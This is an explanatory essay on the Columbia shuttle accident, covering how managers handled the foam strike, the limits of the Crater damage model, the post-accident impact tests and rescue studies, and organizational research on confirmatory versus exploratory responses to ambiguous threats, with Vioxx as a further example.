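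Schomburg phoned the Boeing analysts on the team to ask why they wanted pictures. They answered that an object as big as a large cooler had struck the wing at 500 miles per hour. When he pressed them for more reasons, they did not understand why this one was not enough, but said that at least people would know what had happened if something went terribly wrong. They also asked why they were working so hard if managers had already decided that there was no safety-of-flight issue. He replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

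The team held its third meeting that afternoon and considered adding a slide about the request for pictures to its presentation for managers. Many members still thought the request was valid and wanted managers to hear it, but the team left the slide out.

### The meeting of 24 January

The team presented its results to Don McCormack, the chief manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, at 7 a.m. on Friday. So many engineers attended the 40-minute briefing that some had to stand in the hallway. The team said its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue, but stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit. It also said it had used Crater, a computer model of tile damage, on a piece of debris hundreds of times larger than those in the model's database.

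Their slides made the second warning easy to miss. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, analyzed one of them, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board included his analysis in its report. According to the slide's title, test data indicated "conservatism," meaning that the model tended to overstate damage. The enormous difference in size, which undermined that claim, appeared only at the bottom. Tufte suggested instead a title that called the models irrelevant.

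An hour later McCormack summarized the results for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without slides. The managers had already heard the conclusion before any of the analysis, because Engelauf had told them earlier in the meeting that Mission Control had assured the crew there were "no concerns."

McCormack did pass on some of the uncertainty. He said that the engineers still had one case to run, that the tile damage might be significant, and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where and how it had hit. But he also said that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and Ham focused on that. She asked whether this meant there was no catastrophic damage and only a tile to replace, and he agreed. He mentioned the RCC panels in only one sentence, saying that engineers saw no issue if the foam had hit them, and no manager asked how the engineers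 knew.

Schomburg then said he thought there was no safety-of-flight issue. Ham asked whether NASA had seen pieces of this size before. According to the photo analysts, the strike was larger than any they had seen, but the transcript in the Board's account contains no clear answer to her question. When someone on the phone line said they could not hear the speaker, Ham summarized Schomburg's view, compared the strike to those on earlier flights and asked for questions. The official minutes, which Ham and another manager signed, did not mention the foam.

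Over the weekend the engineers finished the remaining case, a hit near the landing gear door. Rocha talked it through with two Boeing analysts on Sunday 26 January and became more comfortable with the assessment. He e-mailed managers that there was no safety-of-flight issue, even if the foam had hit there. He also complained that Friday's summary had given Ham the impression that the analysis was complete. McCormack corrected this at Monday's management meeting and reported that the conclusion had not changed.

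That same Monday a structural engineering manager at Johnson asked Rocha and several others whether they agreed with the conclusion. They did, though according to the Board they knew that most structural engineers at Johnson still wanted the pictures. An engineer can accept an analysis as the best available and still want to check it, but managers heard only the conclusion.

### The last week

Rocha's e-mail renewed worry among landing gear engineers. Carlisle Campbell at Johnson forwarded it to Bob Daugherty at NASA's Langley Research Center, and they discussed whether Columbia could land safely if heat had destroyed two of its tires. They wanted to use a flight simulator at another NASA center, but managers had not formally requested the work and astronauts were using the simulator for training, so the two engineers arranged to run the tests after hours.

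The simulations suggested that such a landing would be survivable but very serious. Daugherty sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson, including members of the Debris Assessment Team, but shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few engineers. The Board criticized him for this, and criticized him and his managers for not telling the Mission Management Team about their concerns. On 28 January he asked Campbell whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best." None of these engineers considered that Columbia might break up before it reached the runway.

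NASA had one more chance to get pictures. On 29 January William Readdy, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, discussed an offer of Defense Department help with Michael Card of the agency's safety office. The Mission Management Team had concluded without pictures that there was no safety-of-flight issue, so Readdy saw no need to hurry. He was willing to accept the offer only if taking pictures did not interfere with other work, and the military took none.

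The Mission Management Team met for the last time on 31 January, the day before re-entry. The only person to mention the strike was Page, who had made the first request for pictures two weeks earlier. He said that NASA would rush the crew's film of the tank to analysts after landing.

### Silence, rank and the safety staff

Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Board they had not spoken up more because they feared peers and managers would single them out for ridicule. They gave this explanation after the accident, when they had to account for their silence, so it deserves some caution. But it fits what they did at the time, including leaving out the slide.

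Rank also affected how much evidence people had to provide. Schomburg had an office in the shuttle program, which carried more prestige than the engineering departments, and managers accepted his opinion without asking for data. He was an expert on tiles but not on RCC panels, and neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the two. Other engineers had to produce data and follow official channels, although the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the managers themselves relied heavily on informal advice.

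NASA had safety staff whose job was to question decisions like these. They attended meetings of the Debris Assessment Team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team, but the Board found that they mostly listened and agreed. On 22 January, Card contacted two safety officials about a possible request for pictures. One, at Johnson, said he had been told the strike was in-family, although United Space Alliance had classified it as out-of-family. The other, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, said he would defer to shuttle managers. Neither tried to get pictures.

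Contractor safety staff mentioned the strike only twice in their console log during the flight. On 28 January one of them asked whether any safety personnel had taken part in deciding that the strike was harmless. A colleague replied that he had worked on the analysis and agreed with it, and the inquiry ended there.

The safety staff had little power to do more. They depended largely on the shuttle program for their funding and could not do their own detailed analyses, so they had to rely on the people they were supposed to check. The Board concluded that their silence was a failure of the whole organization.

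### How much to blame the managers

Ham and her colleagues have a reasonable defense. The requests that reached the military came from people who had bypassed the official channel and said they were only gathering information. Several managers told Ham that nobody had a requirement for pictures. Two days later the engineers reported that their analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, and Rocha, who had pushed hardest for pictures, accepted that result on 26 January. Managers also already believed that foam was harmless, a view they had inherited from the STS-113 readiness review less than three months earlier.

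After the accident, managers said engineers with a safety concern had a duty to tell them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that leaders had at least as great a duty to give engineers a workable way to speak up. Ham's team skipped most of its daily meetings and gave the engineers almost no guidance. Its members did not ask about the engineers' assumptions, even though McCormack had told them there was great uncertainty. The Board wrote that managers missed the engineers' concerns partly because of "their not asking or listening."

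The Board's harshest judgment was that management "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications." That seems too strong, because on 22 January Ham asked by e-mail whether foam could endanger an orbiter and received an accurate answer. She can more defensibly be criticized for not connecting the answer to the flight in progress. She also had a stake in the answer. She would be a launch integration manager for the next mission, STS-114, and the Board noted that NASA's rules would delay that mission if the reasoning for flying with foam loss proved unsound.

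The Board held individuals accountable for what they did, but it also warned that replacing the people involved would not solve NASA's problems, because organizations shape people's choices in ways they may not notice. The Challenger accident supports this warning, since seventeen years earlier managers had also required engineers to prove danger with data that nobody had collected.

The Board therefore recommended changes to procedures. It wanted the Mission Management Team to train for uncertain emergencies in which managers would have to seek out experts across NASA and its contractors. It also recommended that NASA change its agreement with the government's imagery agency to make photographing every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, so that engineers would get pictures without having to prove they needed them.

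## What the damage analysis, impact tests and rescue study showed

Shuttle managers stopped trying to get pictures of Columbia's wing, believing that the foam had done little harm, that the pictures would probably be poor, and that nobody could help the crew anyway. During the flight, engineers examined only the first belief, using tools based on tests with much smaller debris. After the accident, investigators fired foam at real wing panels, and NASA studied whether it could have saved the crew.

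### The Crater model

Over the weekend after launch, a Boeing engineer estimated the damage to the tiles with a computer model called Crater. Engineers on the Apollo program had written the original formula in 1966 for the pits that tiny meteoroids make. Others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985, and NASA normally used it on launch days to judge whether ice falling from the tank could hurt the orbiter. Nobody had used it before with a shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board prints the equation in symbols. Written out in words, it is:

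```
depth = 0.0195 × (length ÷ diameter)^0.45 × diameter × (foam density)^0.27
        × (speed − threshold speed)^(2/3)
        ÷ [ (tile strength)^(1/4) × (tile density)^(1/6) ]
```

The depth is how far the foam penetrates the tile, and the length and diameter are the foam's. The speed includes only the part perpendicular to the tile's surface, and the threshold is the speed the foam needs to break the tile's coating. The tile's strength is its resistance to crushing, and engineers derived the constant 0.0195 from tests.

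Debris slower than the threshold speed does not penetrate the tile's coating. Above that speed, the depth of penetration grows with the two-thirds power of the excess speed. A piece twice as large in every dimension penetrates twice as deep. The tile's strength matters much less, since a tile would have to be sixteen times as strong to halve the depth.

The angle of the strike matters a great deal because only the foam's speed into the surface counts. Boeing's analysts estimated the foam's total speed at about 750 feet per second. The speed into the tile would be about 65 feet per second at an angle of 5 degrees and about 257 at 20 degrees.

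This kind of equation summarizes test results, so it is reliable only for impacts like those tested. The tests behind Crater used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches and single tiles, but tiles on an orbiter sit in groups.

| Input | Range covered by Crater's tests | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
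| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Tile type | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 |

The foam's speed and density were within the limits, but its volume was 400 times the limit, or 640 times by the larger of Boeing's two size estimates. The largest cylinder in the tests was three-eighths of an inch across and 3 inches long. With everything else equal, the equation gives a depth about eleven times as great for the cylinder that stood in for Columbia's foam as for that test cylinder, and no test had checked that result.

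According to the Board, nobody tested larger debris because engineers did not believe it could ever hit an orbiter. The loss of a large piece of bipod foam on STS-50 in 1992 should have ended that belief, but Crater's most recent tests, in 1999, still used small pieces.

The engineer who ran the Crater model had formal training and a certificate from Boeing, but he had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and Columbia's flight was the first in which the California engineers had no direct role. They were more experienced, but he did not consult them.

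### An alarming result and two reasons to discount it

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. Taken literally, the prediction meant that the foam had exposed the aluminum underneath and the wing might burn through on re-entry.

The Debris Assessment Team discounted Crater's prediction and concluded that the foam had not gone all the way through the tile. In the calibration tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles actually made, so engineers called it a "conservative" tool. The equation also left out the bottom layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the fragile material above it.

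Both reasons had some merit. But the safety margin came from tests with small pieces, and no evidence showed that it held for a piece 400 times as large. The Board wrote that Crater's precision was unknown outside its tested limits, so its answer could have been too low as well as too high. The dense layer was real, but the Board's account mentions no calculation of how much foam it could stop. If Crater was too unreliable to show that the tile had failed, it could not show that the tile had held either, so the reassuring conclusion rested on the engineers' judgment.

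The engineers understood part of this problem, which was one reason they wanted pictures of where the foam had hit. More general codes for simulating impacts existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because checking their results against tests would have taken time. The team had a deadline, so it used Crater, which was quick.

### The estimate for the wing panels

For the RCC panels on the wing's front edge, the team used a different formula that resembled Crater. The formula came from tests in 1984, when engineers fired ice at RCC to help designers decide how thick the panels should be. Ice was then the only debris that anyone considered a realistic threat. The projectile was a cylinder 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long.

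This formula's result was also alarming, since it indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's path produced 15 possible places and angles of impact. Twelve were on tiles and only one was on an RCC panel, at 21 degrees, six degrees over the limit.

The team then reasoned that foam would do less damage than ice because it is less dense, so they raised the limit and concluded that foam striking at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. The Board describes this as a qualitative extrapolation combined with engineering judgment. Some engineers were uncomfortable with it, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

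The team needed to know how much less damage foam would do to a panel than an equal volume of ice. It would certainly do less, but the team could not work out the difference from the ice tests. The new limit also equaled the angle in the one dangerous scenario, which left no margin for error in the angle or the size of the foam. Assuming the usual density of ice, the 1984 projectile weighed a little over an ounce. By Boeing's size estimates, the foam weighed 15 to 36 times as much.

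The team may have paid less attention to the panels because the foam hit tiles in twelve of the fifteen scenarios. But an unlikely hit on a part that cannot tolerate a hole can deserve more work than a likely hit on a part that has often survived damage.

### Firing foam at the wing

After the accident, many people at NASA still doubted that foam could break an RCC panel. The Board had planned only to oversee NASA's impact tests, but took a more active part after disputes over how to run them. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center insisted that the foam had been no larger than 855 cubic inches, despite what the Board considered overwhelming evidence. NASA still relied on the Crater model, and one of its working groups wanted to use the tests to validate it.

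The tests took place at Southwest Research Institute, which had a nitrogen-powered gun for studying bird strikes on aircraft. Engineers fitted it with a 35-foot rectangular barrel. The target was a section of the wing's front edge, mounted on a support as strong as Columbia's own. About 200 sensors recorded the impacts, along with cameras taking up to 7,000 frames per second. The projectile, a block of the same foam as the bipod ramp, measured 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches and weighed 1.67 pounds.

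The gun could not reproduce the spin of Columbia's foam, so the engineers added three degrees to the angle of impact to compensate. Spare RCC panels were scarce, and each could be shot only once because RCC is brittle and the first shot could leave hidden cracks that would spoil a second test. The engineers therefore practiced on fiberglass panels from Enterprise, the first orbiter.

The impact tests had begun with a landing gear door, before the evidence pointed to the front edge of the wing. Foam hitting the tiles at angles below 20 degrees did insignificant damage, and in flight it would have hit the door at only about 5 degrees. The Debris Assessment Team had been right that Crater overestimated the danger, at least for this part of the orbiter.

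The first RCC target was panel 6 from the orbiter Discovery, which had flown 30 missions. The shot left a 5.5-inch crack through the panel's rib and another crack in the T-seal, the strip that closes the gap between neighboring panels. This damage would probably not have let in enough hot air to cause serious harm unless the cracks had grown. However, the neighboring panels in this test were fiberglass, and the Board thought RCC panels might have led to worse damage.

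Engineers next tested panel 8 from Atlantis, which had flown 26 missions, with real RCC panels beside it. The foam struck at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees. Engineers had turned the barrel so that the block's whole 11.5-inch edge hit the panel at once. The foam made a hole about 16 by 17 inches, with cracks up to 11 inches long.

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared. The 0.757-kilogram block was moving at 237 meters per second, so it carried about 21,000 joules, or 15,700 foot-pounds, slightly less than the 16,600 foot-pounds of the strike on Columbia. A 1,500-kilogram car moving at 12 miles per hour has about the same energy as the block.

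The angle of impact explains why such a block could smash a panel but barely mark the tiles on a door. At 25.1 degrees, the component of the foam's velocity directed into the panel was 330 feet per second, which carried about 2,800 foot-pounds of energy. At 5 degrees, the same block would drive into a tile at only 68 feet per second, with about 120 foot-pounds. The energy directed into the surface was about 24 times greater at the panel.

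Large pieces of the broken panel stayed inside the test wing, the two biggest measuring 86 and 75 square inches. The Board suggested that a similar piece could have floated out of Columbia's wing on the second day of the flight and been the object that military radars tracked. Both test pieces were smaller than the 140 square inches needed to match the radar data, but the Board did not expect the test to duplicate the damage exactly.

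The tests showed that the RCC panels could withstand far more than their designers had required, so Michael Stoner was in a sense right when he wrote, the day after launch, that RCC was extremely resilient to impacts. But the designers had required almost no impact resistance, so a panel could greatly exceed the specification and still break.

Engineers aimed the two shots to put the greatest load on the area under study. One produced cracks, and the other, fired at panel 8, made a huge hole. Two shots are too few to show how often foam of this size would break a panel, but the panel 8 test proved that a strike like Columbia's could be fatal, which many people had denied. The evidence that Columbia's strike was fatal comes mainly from the wreckage and the wing's sensors.

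The test results also limit what one can conclude from the Board's finding that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the strike's effect. The Board found that NASA's tools for evaluating such damage, including Crater, were inadequate, and that RCC's response to an impact was hard to predict because it varied so much with the details. With the tools they had in January, engineers were unlikely to determine the damage by calculation or experiment before reentry, and looking at the wing would have been much faster.

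### How long Columbia could have stayed in orbit

On the day of the accident, Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle program, said managers had not sought pictures because "there was zero that we could do about it" (Spaceflight Now, *Columbia rescue mission feasible, but unlikely*, 2003). Linda Ham had said much the same during the flight. The Board heard this claim from so many people that it told NASA to check it.

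NASA engineers delivered the *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* in May 2003. The Board had told them to assume that someone recognized the damage early and that managers decided quickly, without regard to risk. In their scenario, managers learn of the strike on 17 January and ask for military pictures the next day, but the pictures are inconclusive. Astronauts inspect the wing during a spacewalk on 20 January and find a plainly dangerous hole.

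Columbia had no robotic arm on this flight and its crew could not see the inner panels from the windows, so two astronauts would have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. One would have taped towels to his boots to protect the wing, held on to the edge of the cargo bay door, and stretched across to the wing. The other would have climbed down him to look at the underside. They had no suitable camera, so they would have had to describe what they saw. Two experienced spacewalkers and two flight controllers tried the procedure in virtual reality and judged it moderately difficult, with a low risk to the crew and a high chance of a clear answer.

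How long the crew could wait for rescue then depended on supplies. The first to run out would be lithium hydroxide, which removes exhaled carbon dioxide from the air. Columbia carried 69 cans of it, and NASA calculated that they could last 30 days, until the morning of 15 February. To make them last that long, the crew would have to give up exercise and experiments, sleep 12 hours a day and kill the laboratory animals on board. If the astronauts could not rest that much, they could accept more carbon dioxide. The normal limit was about 2 percent of the air, and flight surgeons thought that 3.5 percent might cause headaches, fatigue and shortness of breath but no lasting harm.

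Oxygen would have lasted slightly longer, a little over 31 days allowing for the spacewalks needed for a rescue, if the crew had turned off most of the equipment. Food and water were sufficient. So a mission planned for 16 days could have lasted almost twice as long, but only if the crew had started saving supplies early.

### Rescue by Atlantis

NASA was already preparing another shuttle, Atlantis, for a 1 March flight to the space station. Its engines were in place, and workers had joined its fuel tank to its boosters on 7 January. NASA estimated that crews working around the clock from 20 January could have it ready by about 10 February. They would have to finish the work at the launch pad in 11 days, compared with a record of 14.

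The Board wrote that NASA could do this without skipping any necessary tests, but NASA's study lists steps that the schedule left out, including two rehearsals for the launch team, a test for helium leaks and the formal Flight Readiness Review. NASA considered the risk of omitting the tests low. A leak would show up in the countdown anyway, and workers would have no time to fix one even if they found it earlier.

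Atlantis could have launched on the evening of 9 February and reached Columbia the next day. A launch on either of the next two evenings would have brought it there on 13 February, about 36 hours before Columbia's lithium hydroxide ran out. Weather records show that conditions on those days allowed a launch.

Four astronauts would fly Atlantis. The two shuttles would face each other with their cargo bays open, about 20 feet apart, while a pilot held Atlantis in position by hand for eight or nine hours. Spacewalkers would first carry over fresh lithium hydroxide and two spare spacesuits. They would then bring Columbia's crew across two at a time and send the suits back for the next pair. All eleven would return in Atlantis, and Mission Control would steer the empty Columbia into the Pacific.

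NASA rated most of the steps as low or moderate risk. The exception was training the spacewalkers in two weeks instead of the usual 40 to 50, which it rated as moderate to high risk. It added that the total risk was higher than the separate ratings indicated, because everyone would be hurrying at once and trying several techniques for the first time.

Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, told reporters that a rescue needed "five or six 'ifs'" to come true. According to Spaceflight Now, these were faster preparation of Atlantis, a countdown without breakdowns, good weather, the meeting in orbit, holding the two shuttles together, and the spacewalks. Gehman thought a rescue was conceivable but "not even highly likely." If each of the six had an independent 90 percent chance, all would succeed a little over half the time. At 80 percent each, they would all succeed about one time in four.

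Gehman pointed out that the study assumed managers knew there was a hole in the wing, when nobody had told them so in January. The study also took for granted that NASA would launch Atlantis with the same kind of foam ramp that had just damaged Columbia. Ramps of that kind had lost foam on at least two of the last three flights. Gehman thought the decision would depend on how certain the damage was, and that managers would hesitate over a tiny hole but would probably launch if the crew was otherwise certain to die.

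### Repair in orbit

The other plan was to patch the wing with whatever was aboard. In NASA's plan for a six-inch hole in panel 8, an astronaut working from a ladder from the crew cabin would push a bag into the hole and pack it with metal tools and scraps. The astronaut would then add water bags, fill them through a hose from the airlock, and cover the opening with insulation. Keeping the wing in shadow for three to six days would freeze the water. The study also considered a missing length of T-seal, which the crew would replace with pieces of tile taken from less important parts of the orbiter.

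The patch of ice and metal would have had to delay the burning of the wing's main beam until the shuttle had slowed and descended to 34,000 feet. The crew would then have bailed out, because no patch could have made Columbia fit to land. NASA could not calculate whether the patch would last that long, and it rated the chance of success as low. The astronauts might also have enlarged the hole while working on it.

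The real hole may have been much larger than the six-inch one in the study. The hole that foam made in the test panel had nearly ten times the area. A hole that size would have been easier for an astronaut to see but far harder to fill, which would have strengthened the case for sending Atlantis instead of attempting a repair.

The other options for saving the crew were worse or impossible. Columbia had far too little fuel to reach the space station, which was in a different orbit. In an earlier review, NASA also concluded that the orbiter could not have survived re-entry even if the crew had lightened it by throwing 15 tons of equipment overboard. Spaceflight Now, reporting on that review, wrote that engineers did not believe Atlantis could have reached orbit before Columbia's lithium hydroxide ran out. They changed their estimate only when NASA worked through the schedule in detail.

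### Whether pictures would have shown the hole

The public record does not settle how much military pictures would have revealed. According to NASA's study, they "may or may not have been conclusive," depending on the size of the damage. Dittemore recalled that NASA had asked for pictures of an orbiter that lost its drag parachute door at liftoff, and that those pictures were not very useful. But that door was at the back of the orbiter, and one disappointing attempt is weak evidence of what the best equipment could show of a wing.

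In the rescue study, NASA's engineers planned for astronauts to inspect the wing if the pictures were unclear. Even an inspection would not have caught all damage. The study assumed a visible hole and excluded damage such as a crack or a broken attachment behind a panel. If the foam had done the kind of damage seen in the panel 6 test, a spacewalker might have found only a crack and been unable to judge whether it would spread.

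The timing of the pictures mattered as much as their quality. The Board concluded that a rescue by Atlantis would have been conceivable if managers had known for certain of potentially catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the sixteen-day flight. That day was 22 January, when NASA withdrew its request to the military. Bob Page's request on 17 January came early enough, but Rodney Rocha's e-mail on the afternoon of the 21st left only hours. The Debris Assessment Team presented its results on the 24th, so waiting for them before deciding about pictures would have taken too long.

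### What the pictures were worth

A simple calculation makes it easier to see how the managers' beliefs fitted together. Its numbers are illustrative, since neither NASA nor the Board published such estimates. Let *p* be the chance that the strike had made a fatal breach, *q* the chance that pictures would reveal it, and *s* the chance that a rescue would then succeed. With seven people aboard:

Expected lives saved = 7 × *p* × *q* × *s*

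Suppose that *p* is 0.02. This is a modest figure. It is a little below 1 in 37 per flight, a risk that was still plausible after 112 flights without a loss caused by foam, and this strike was the largest the photo analysts had seen. If *q* and *s* are both 0.5, the result is 0.035 lives, equivalent to a 1 in 200 chance of saving the whole crew.

| *p* | *q* | *s* | Expected lives saved | Chance of saving the crew |
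|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0014 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Any | Any | 0 | 0 | None |

Getting the pictures would have interrupted some experiments and required some work by the military. Most people would accept that for a one in 200 chance of saving seven lives. If the chance were one in 5,000, the decision would be more debatable.

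Managers doubted all three factors. They thought foam was harmless, which lowers *p*, and that pictures would be poor, which lowers *q*. Neither doubt brings the result to zero, so anyone relying on them would still have to weigh a small chance of saving the crew against the small effort of getting pictures. Managers also claimed that nothing could be done, which would make *s* exactly zero. Pictures then couldn't help the crew even if the wing was certainly broken. Only this claim could justify the refusal by itself, and the Board found that managers held it "without study."

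The formula leaves out the danger of acting on pictures. A rescue would endanger four more astronauts. If the pictures were misleading and the wing was sound, a rescue would also endanger seven people who could have come home safely, and NASA would discard a working orbiter.

Suppose a hurried rescue has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone involved. When the breach is real, the added risk to Atlantis's crew amounts to an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.05, or 0.002 lives. If pictures wrongly show a fatal hole in a sound wing 1 percent of the time, needless rescues add an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.01 × 11 × 0.05, or about 0.005 lives. Subtracting both from the benefit of 0.035 lives leaves about 0.028. The benefit disappears only if the false-alarm rate reaches about 6 percent.

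That threshold depends heavily on *s*, the chance that a rescue succeeds. If *s* is only 10 percent, false alarms need to stay below about 1 percent. A spacewalk inspection would help keep false alarms low, because astronauts would see the panel from a few feet away before anyone committed to launching Atlantis.

But these are drawbacks of launching Atlantis, and NASA could have asked for pictures without committing to a launch. Managers could have looked at the wing, found the evidence too weak, and left Atlantis in its hangar. As long as they could be trusted to weigh the result sensibly, pictures could only have given them more options, though some science would have been lost. The risk to a second crew was a good reason to demand strong evidence before a rescue, and pictures were a way to get it.

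Someone could have estimated *s* without pictures, starting by asking how long the lithium hydroxide would last and how soon Kennedy Space Center could launch Atlantis. Don McCormack told the Mission Management Team on 21 January that engineers were discussing what they could do if the wing was damaged. According to the Board's transcript, Ham answered that there was not much anyone could do.

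## Confirmatory and exploratory responses

During Columbia's flight, NASA's managers responded to the foam strike by phoning colleagues, rereading an old justification for flying with foam loss, consulting a tile expert and hearing the results of an engineering analysis. By the end, they still believed, as most of them had on the second day, that any damage could be dealt with after landing.

In "The Recovery Window," Edmondson, Roberto, Bohmer, Ferlins and Feldman tried to explain how an organization can do this much about a warning and learn so little from it. The chapter appeared in *Organization at the limit* (2005), a book about the accident edited by William Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun. Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson then presented the argument to managers in *Facing ambiguous threats* (2006). They examined only Columbia in depth, and their other examples are short.

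### The recovery window

A *recovery window* is the time between the first sign of a threat and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. Columbia's window opened on the morning of 17 January 2003, when analysts saw the strike on film. It closed at the latest when the crew fired the engines to leave orbit on 1 February. The window for a rescue by Atlantis was much shorter, about five days, because the Board thought managers would have needed to know about the damage before 22 January.

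People in a recovery window usually don't know how long it is. Linda Ham's remark that nobody could do anything about a damaged wing implied that there was no window, but nobody had checked. So one of the first things to find out about a possible threat is how much time there is and what could still help. The window's length can also depend on what people do. Columbia's crew could have stayed in orbit for about 30 days, but only if they had started saving supplies early.

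The idea of a recovery window is useful only for threats that develop slowly enough for someone to investigate. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) describes the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents," which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and depend so closely on one another that a small failure spreads before anyone understands it. Columbia was such a system during its descent, but the broken wing did no harm during the two weeks in orbit.

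### Two ways to respond

In a *confirmatory response*, people react to an unclear sign of danger by looking for evidence that things are safe, as they already believe. In an *exploratory response*, they treat the sign as possibly serious and quickly gather evidence that could show whether it is. At a workshop Miller describes, Edmondson said that people are "predisposed to a confirmatory response" because it is natural and makes them feel better. She concluded that leaders have to push for exploratory responses.

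The flight provides examples of confirmatory behavior on each point where the two responses differ.

| | Confirmatory response during the flight | Exploratory alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Foam damage is a maintenance problem unless someone proves otherwise | The wing may be broken until someone shows that it is sound |
| Questions asked | Does anyone have a requirement for pictures? | Where did the foam hit, and what could pictures show? |
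| Use of experts | Managers relied on a tile specialist who shared their view | Managers also consult specialists in RCC and people who disagree |
| Treatment of dissent | Engineers needed data and the right channel before their worry counted | Managers ask for doubts and do not punish people whose doubts prove wrong |
| Tests run | One analysis, using models far outside their tested range | Several quick checks, including pictures, that could change the plan |

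Assuming the worst is not the same as exploring. Someone who is convinced that the wing is broken can also look only for supporting evidence, and may end up launching a dangerous rescue for a crew that could have landed safely. Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty* quotes the organizational psychologist Karl Weick making a similar point. He writes that overconfident people avoid curiosity because they think they already know enough, that overcautious people avoid it for fear of becoming even less certain, and that neither group makes good judgments.

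### Why organizations look for reassurance

Edmondson sorted the workshop's explanations of NASA's behavior into three levels: how individuals think, how groups behave, and how the organization works.

People tend to dismiss evidence that contradicts what they already believe. Words and familiar comparisons can make this easier. Edmondson points out that "foam" doesn't sound frightening and that a "shuttle" sounds like a predictable, even boring, way to travel. One manager logged that Columbia's foam was about as big as the piece lost on STS-112, which was reassuring only to someone who forgot that the earlier piece had hit a booster. Roberto cites research showing that even experts often focus on similarities and neglect differences when they reason by analogy.

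At the group level, the analysis emphasizes *psychological safety*, Edmondson's term for a shared belief that people can speak up without suffering for it. A lecture on HSTalks, a collection of recorded talks, uses Rodney Rocha as an example of its absence. About eight days into the flight, Rocha attended a Mission Management Team meeting of perhaps 35 people and did not mention his concern. When Charlie Gibson of ABC News later asked why, he said, "I just couldn't do it," and that Ham was "way up here." He gave this explanation after the accident, but he had also decided not to send his angry e-mail during the flight.

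The organization's structure mattered too. Without Tiger Team status, the Debris Assessment Team had no authority to order pictures. Its members all wanted the pictures and freely said so to one another, but they had to persuade someone else to order them.

Roberto argues that these levels reinforce one another. He had earlier studied the May 1996 Mount Everest disaster and concluded that a lack of psychological safety makes individual bias worse, because nobody questions a mistaken assumption. Complex systems then make the mistake more harmful. The manager's comparison with STS-112 illustrates how a mistaken assumption can go unquestioned, since any engineer who knew what the earlier foam had hit could easily have corrected it.

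The explanation is plausible, but it can fit most failures after the fact, because almost any bad decision involves individuals with beliefs, groups with differences in rank, and an organization with rules. It also doesn't help a manager with limited time decide which of these to fix first.

### Practice, amplify, experiment

Roberto and colleagues recommend three things to organizations that want to respond better.

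They first advise practicing teamwork under pressure, because people improvise badly when frightened and short of time. Regular rehearsals for many kinds of threat help team members learn one another's strengths and informal roles. Their example is Morgan Stanley's information technology group, which rehearses for natural disasters, terrorism and attacks by hackers. NASA's Mission Management Team could have rehearsed a flight in which damage was possible but unconfirmed. The Board later recommended such training.

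When an unclear sign of a threat appears, managers should amplify it by starting a short, intense period of inquiry. People should ask uncomfortable questions and not be punished if the threat turns out to be harmless. The time limit lets managers take a worry seriously without committing the organization to it indefinitely. Ham might have asked the engineers herself what they most needed to know, and given them two days to answer.

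Finally, the organization should experiment quickly and cheaply, since formal research may take too long. Electronic Arts, a video game company, builds crude prototypes of a proposed feature to see how players react before paying to develop it fully. Columbia's engineers did not have time to fire foam at wing panels, which took the Board months, but someone could have asked astronaut David Brown for the rest of his film of the tank, found out what military pictures would show, and counted the cans of lithium hydroxide.

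The business examples illustrate the advice but are not evidence that it prevents disasters. Electronic Arts is testing what customers like and can tolerate many failures. Hospitals that send rapid response teams to patients with early warning signs come closer to testing the advice, because they can count the cardiac arrests that follow.

The authors also offer a short self-test, under which a company is unprepared if it spends more time reacting to small emergencies than preventing them, lacks a clear process for unclear threats, or discourages people from voicing concern. NASA would have passed part of this test on paper because it had a process for out-of-family events, with a specially empowered team, but it did not use that process.

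### Vioxx

The authors also cite Merck, which they say played down early, unclear data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters*, a Merck trial published in 2000 found that patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on naproxen, a competing drug. Merck kept selling Vioxx until 2004, when an outside panel recommended stopping a trial of the drug against another disease because patients on Vioxx had twice the risk of those on a placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug.

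The 2000 result was ambiguous because the trial compared Vioxx with another active drug, naproxen. Vioxx might have caused heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented them. Either would produce a gap between the groups. A comparison with a placebo could separate these explanations, and the 2004 trial did so almost by accident. The exploratory response in 2000 would have been to start a trial designed to answer the question.

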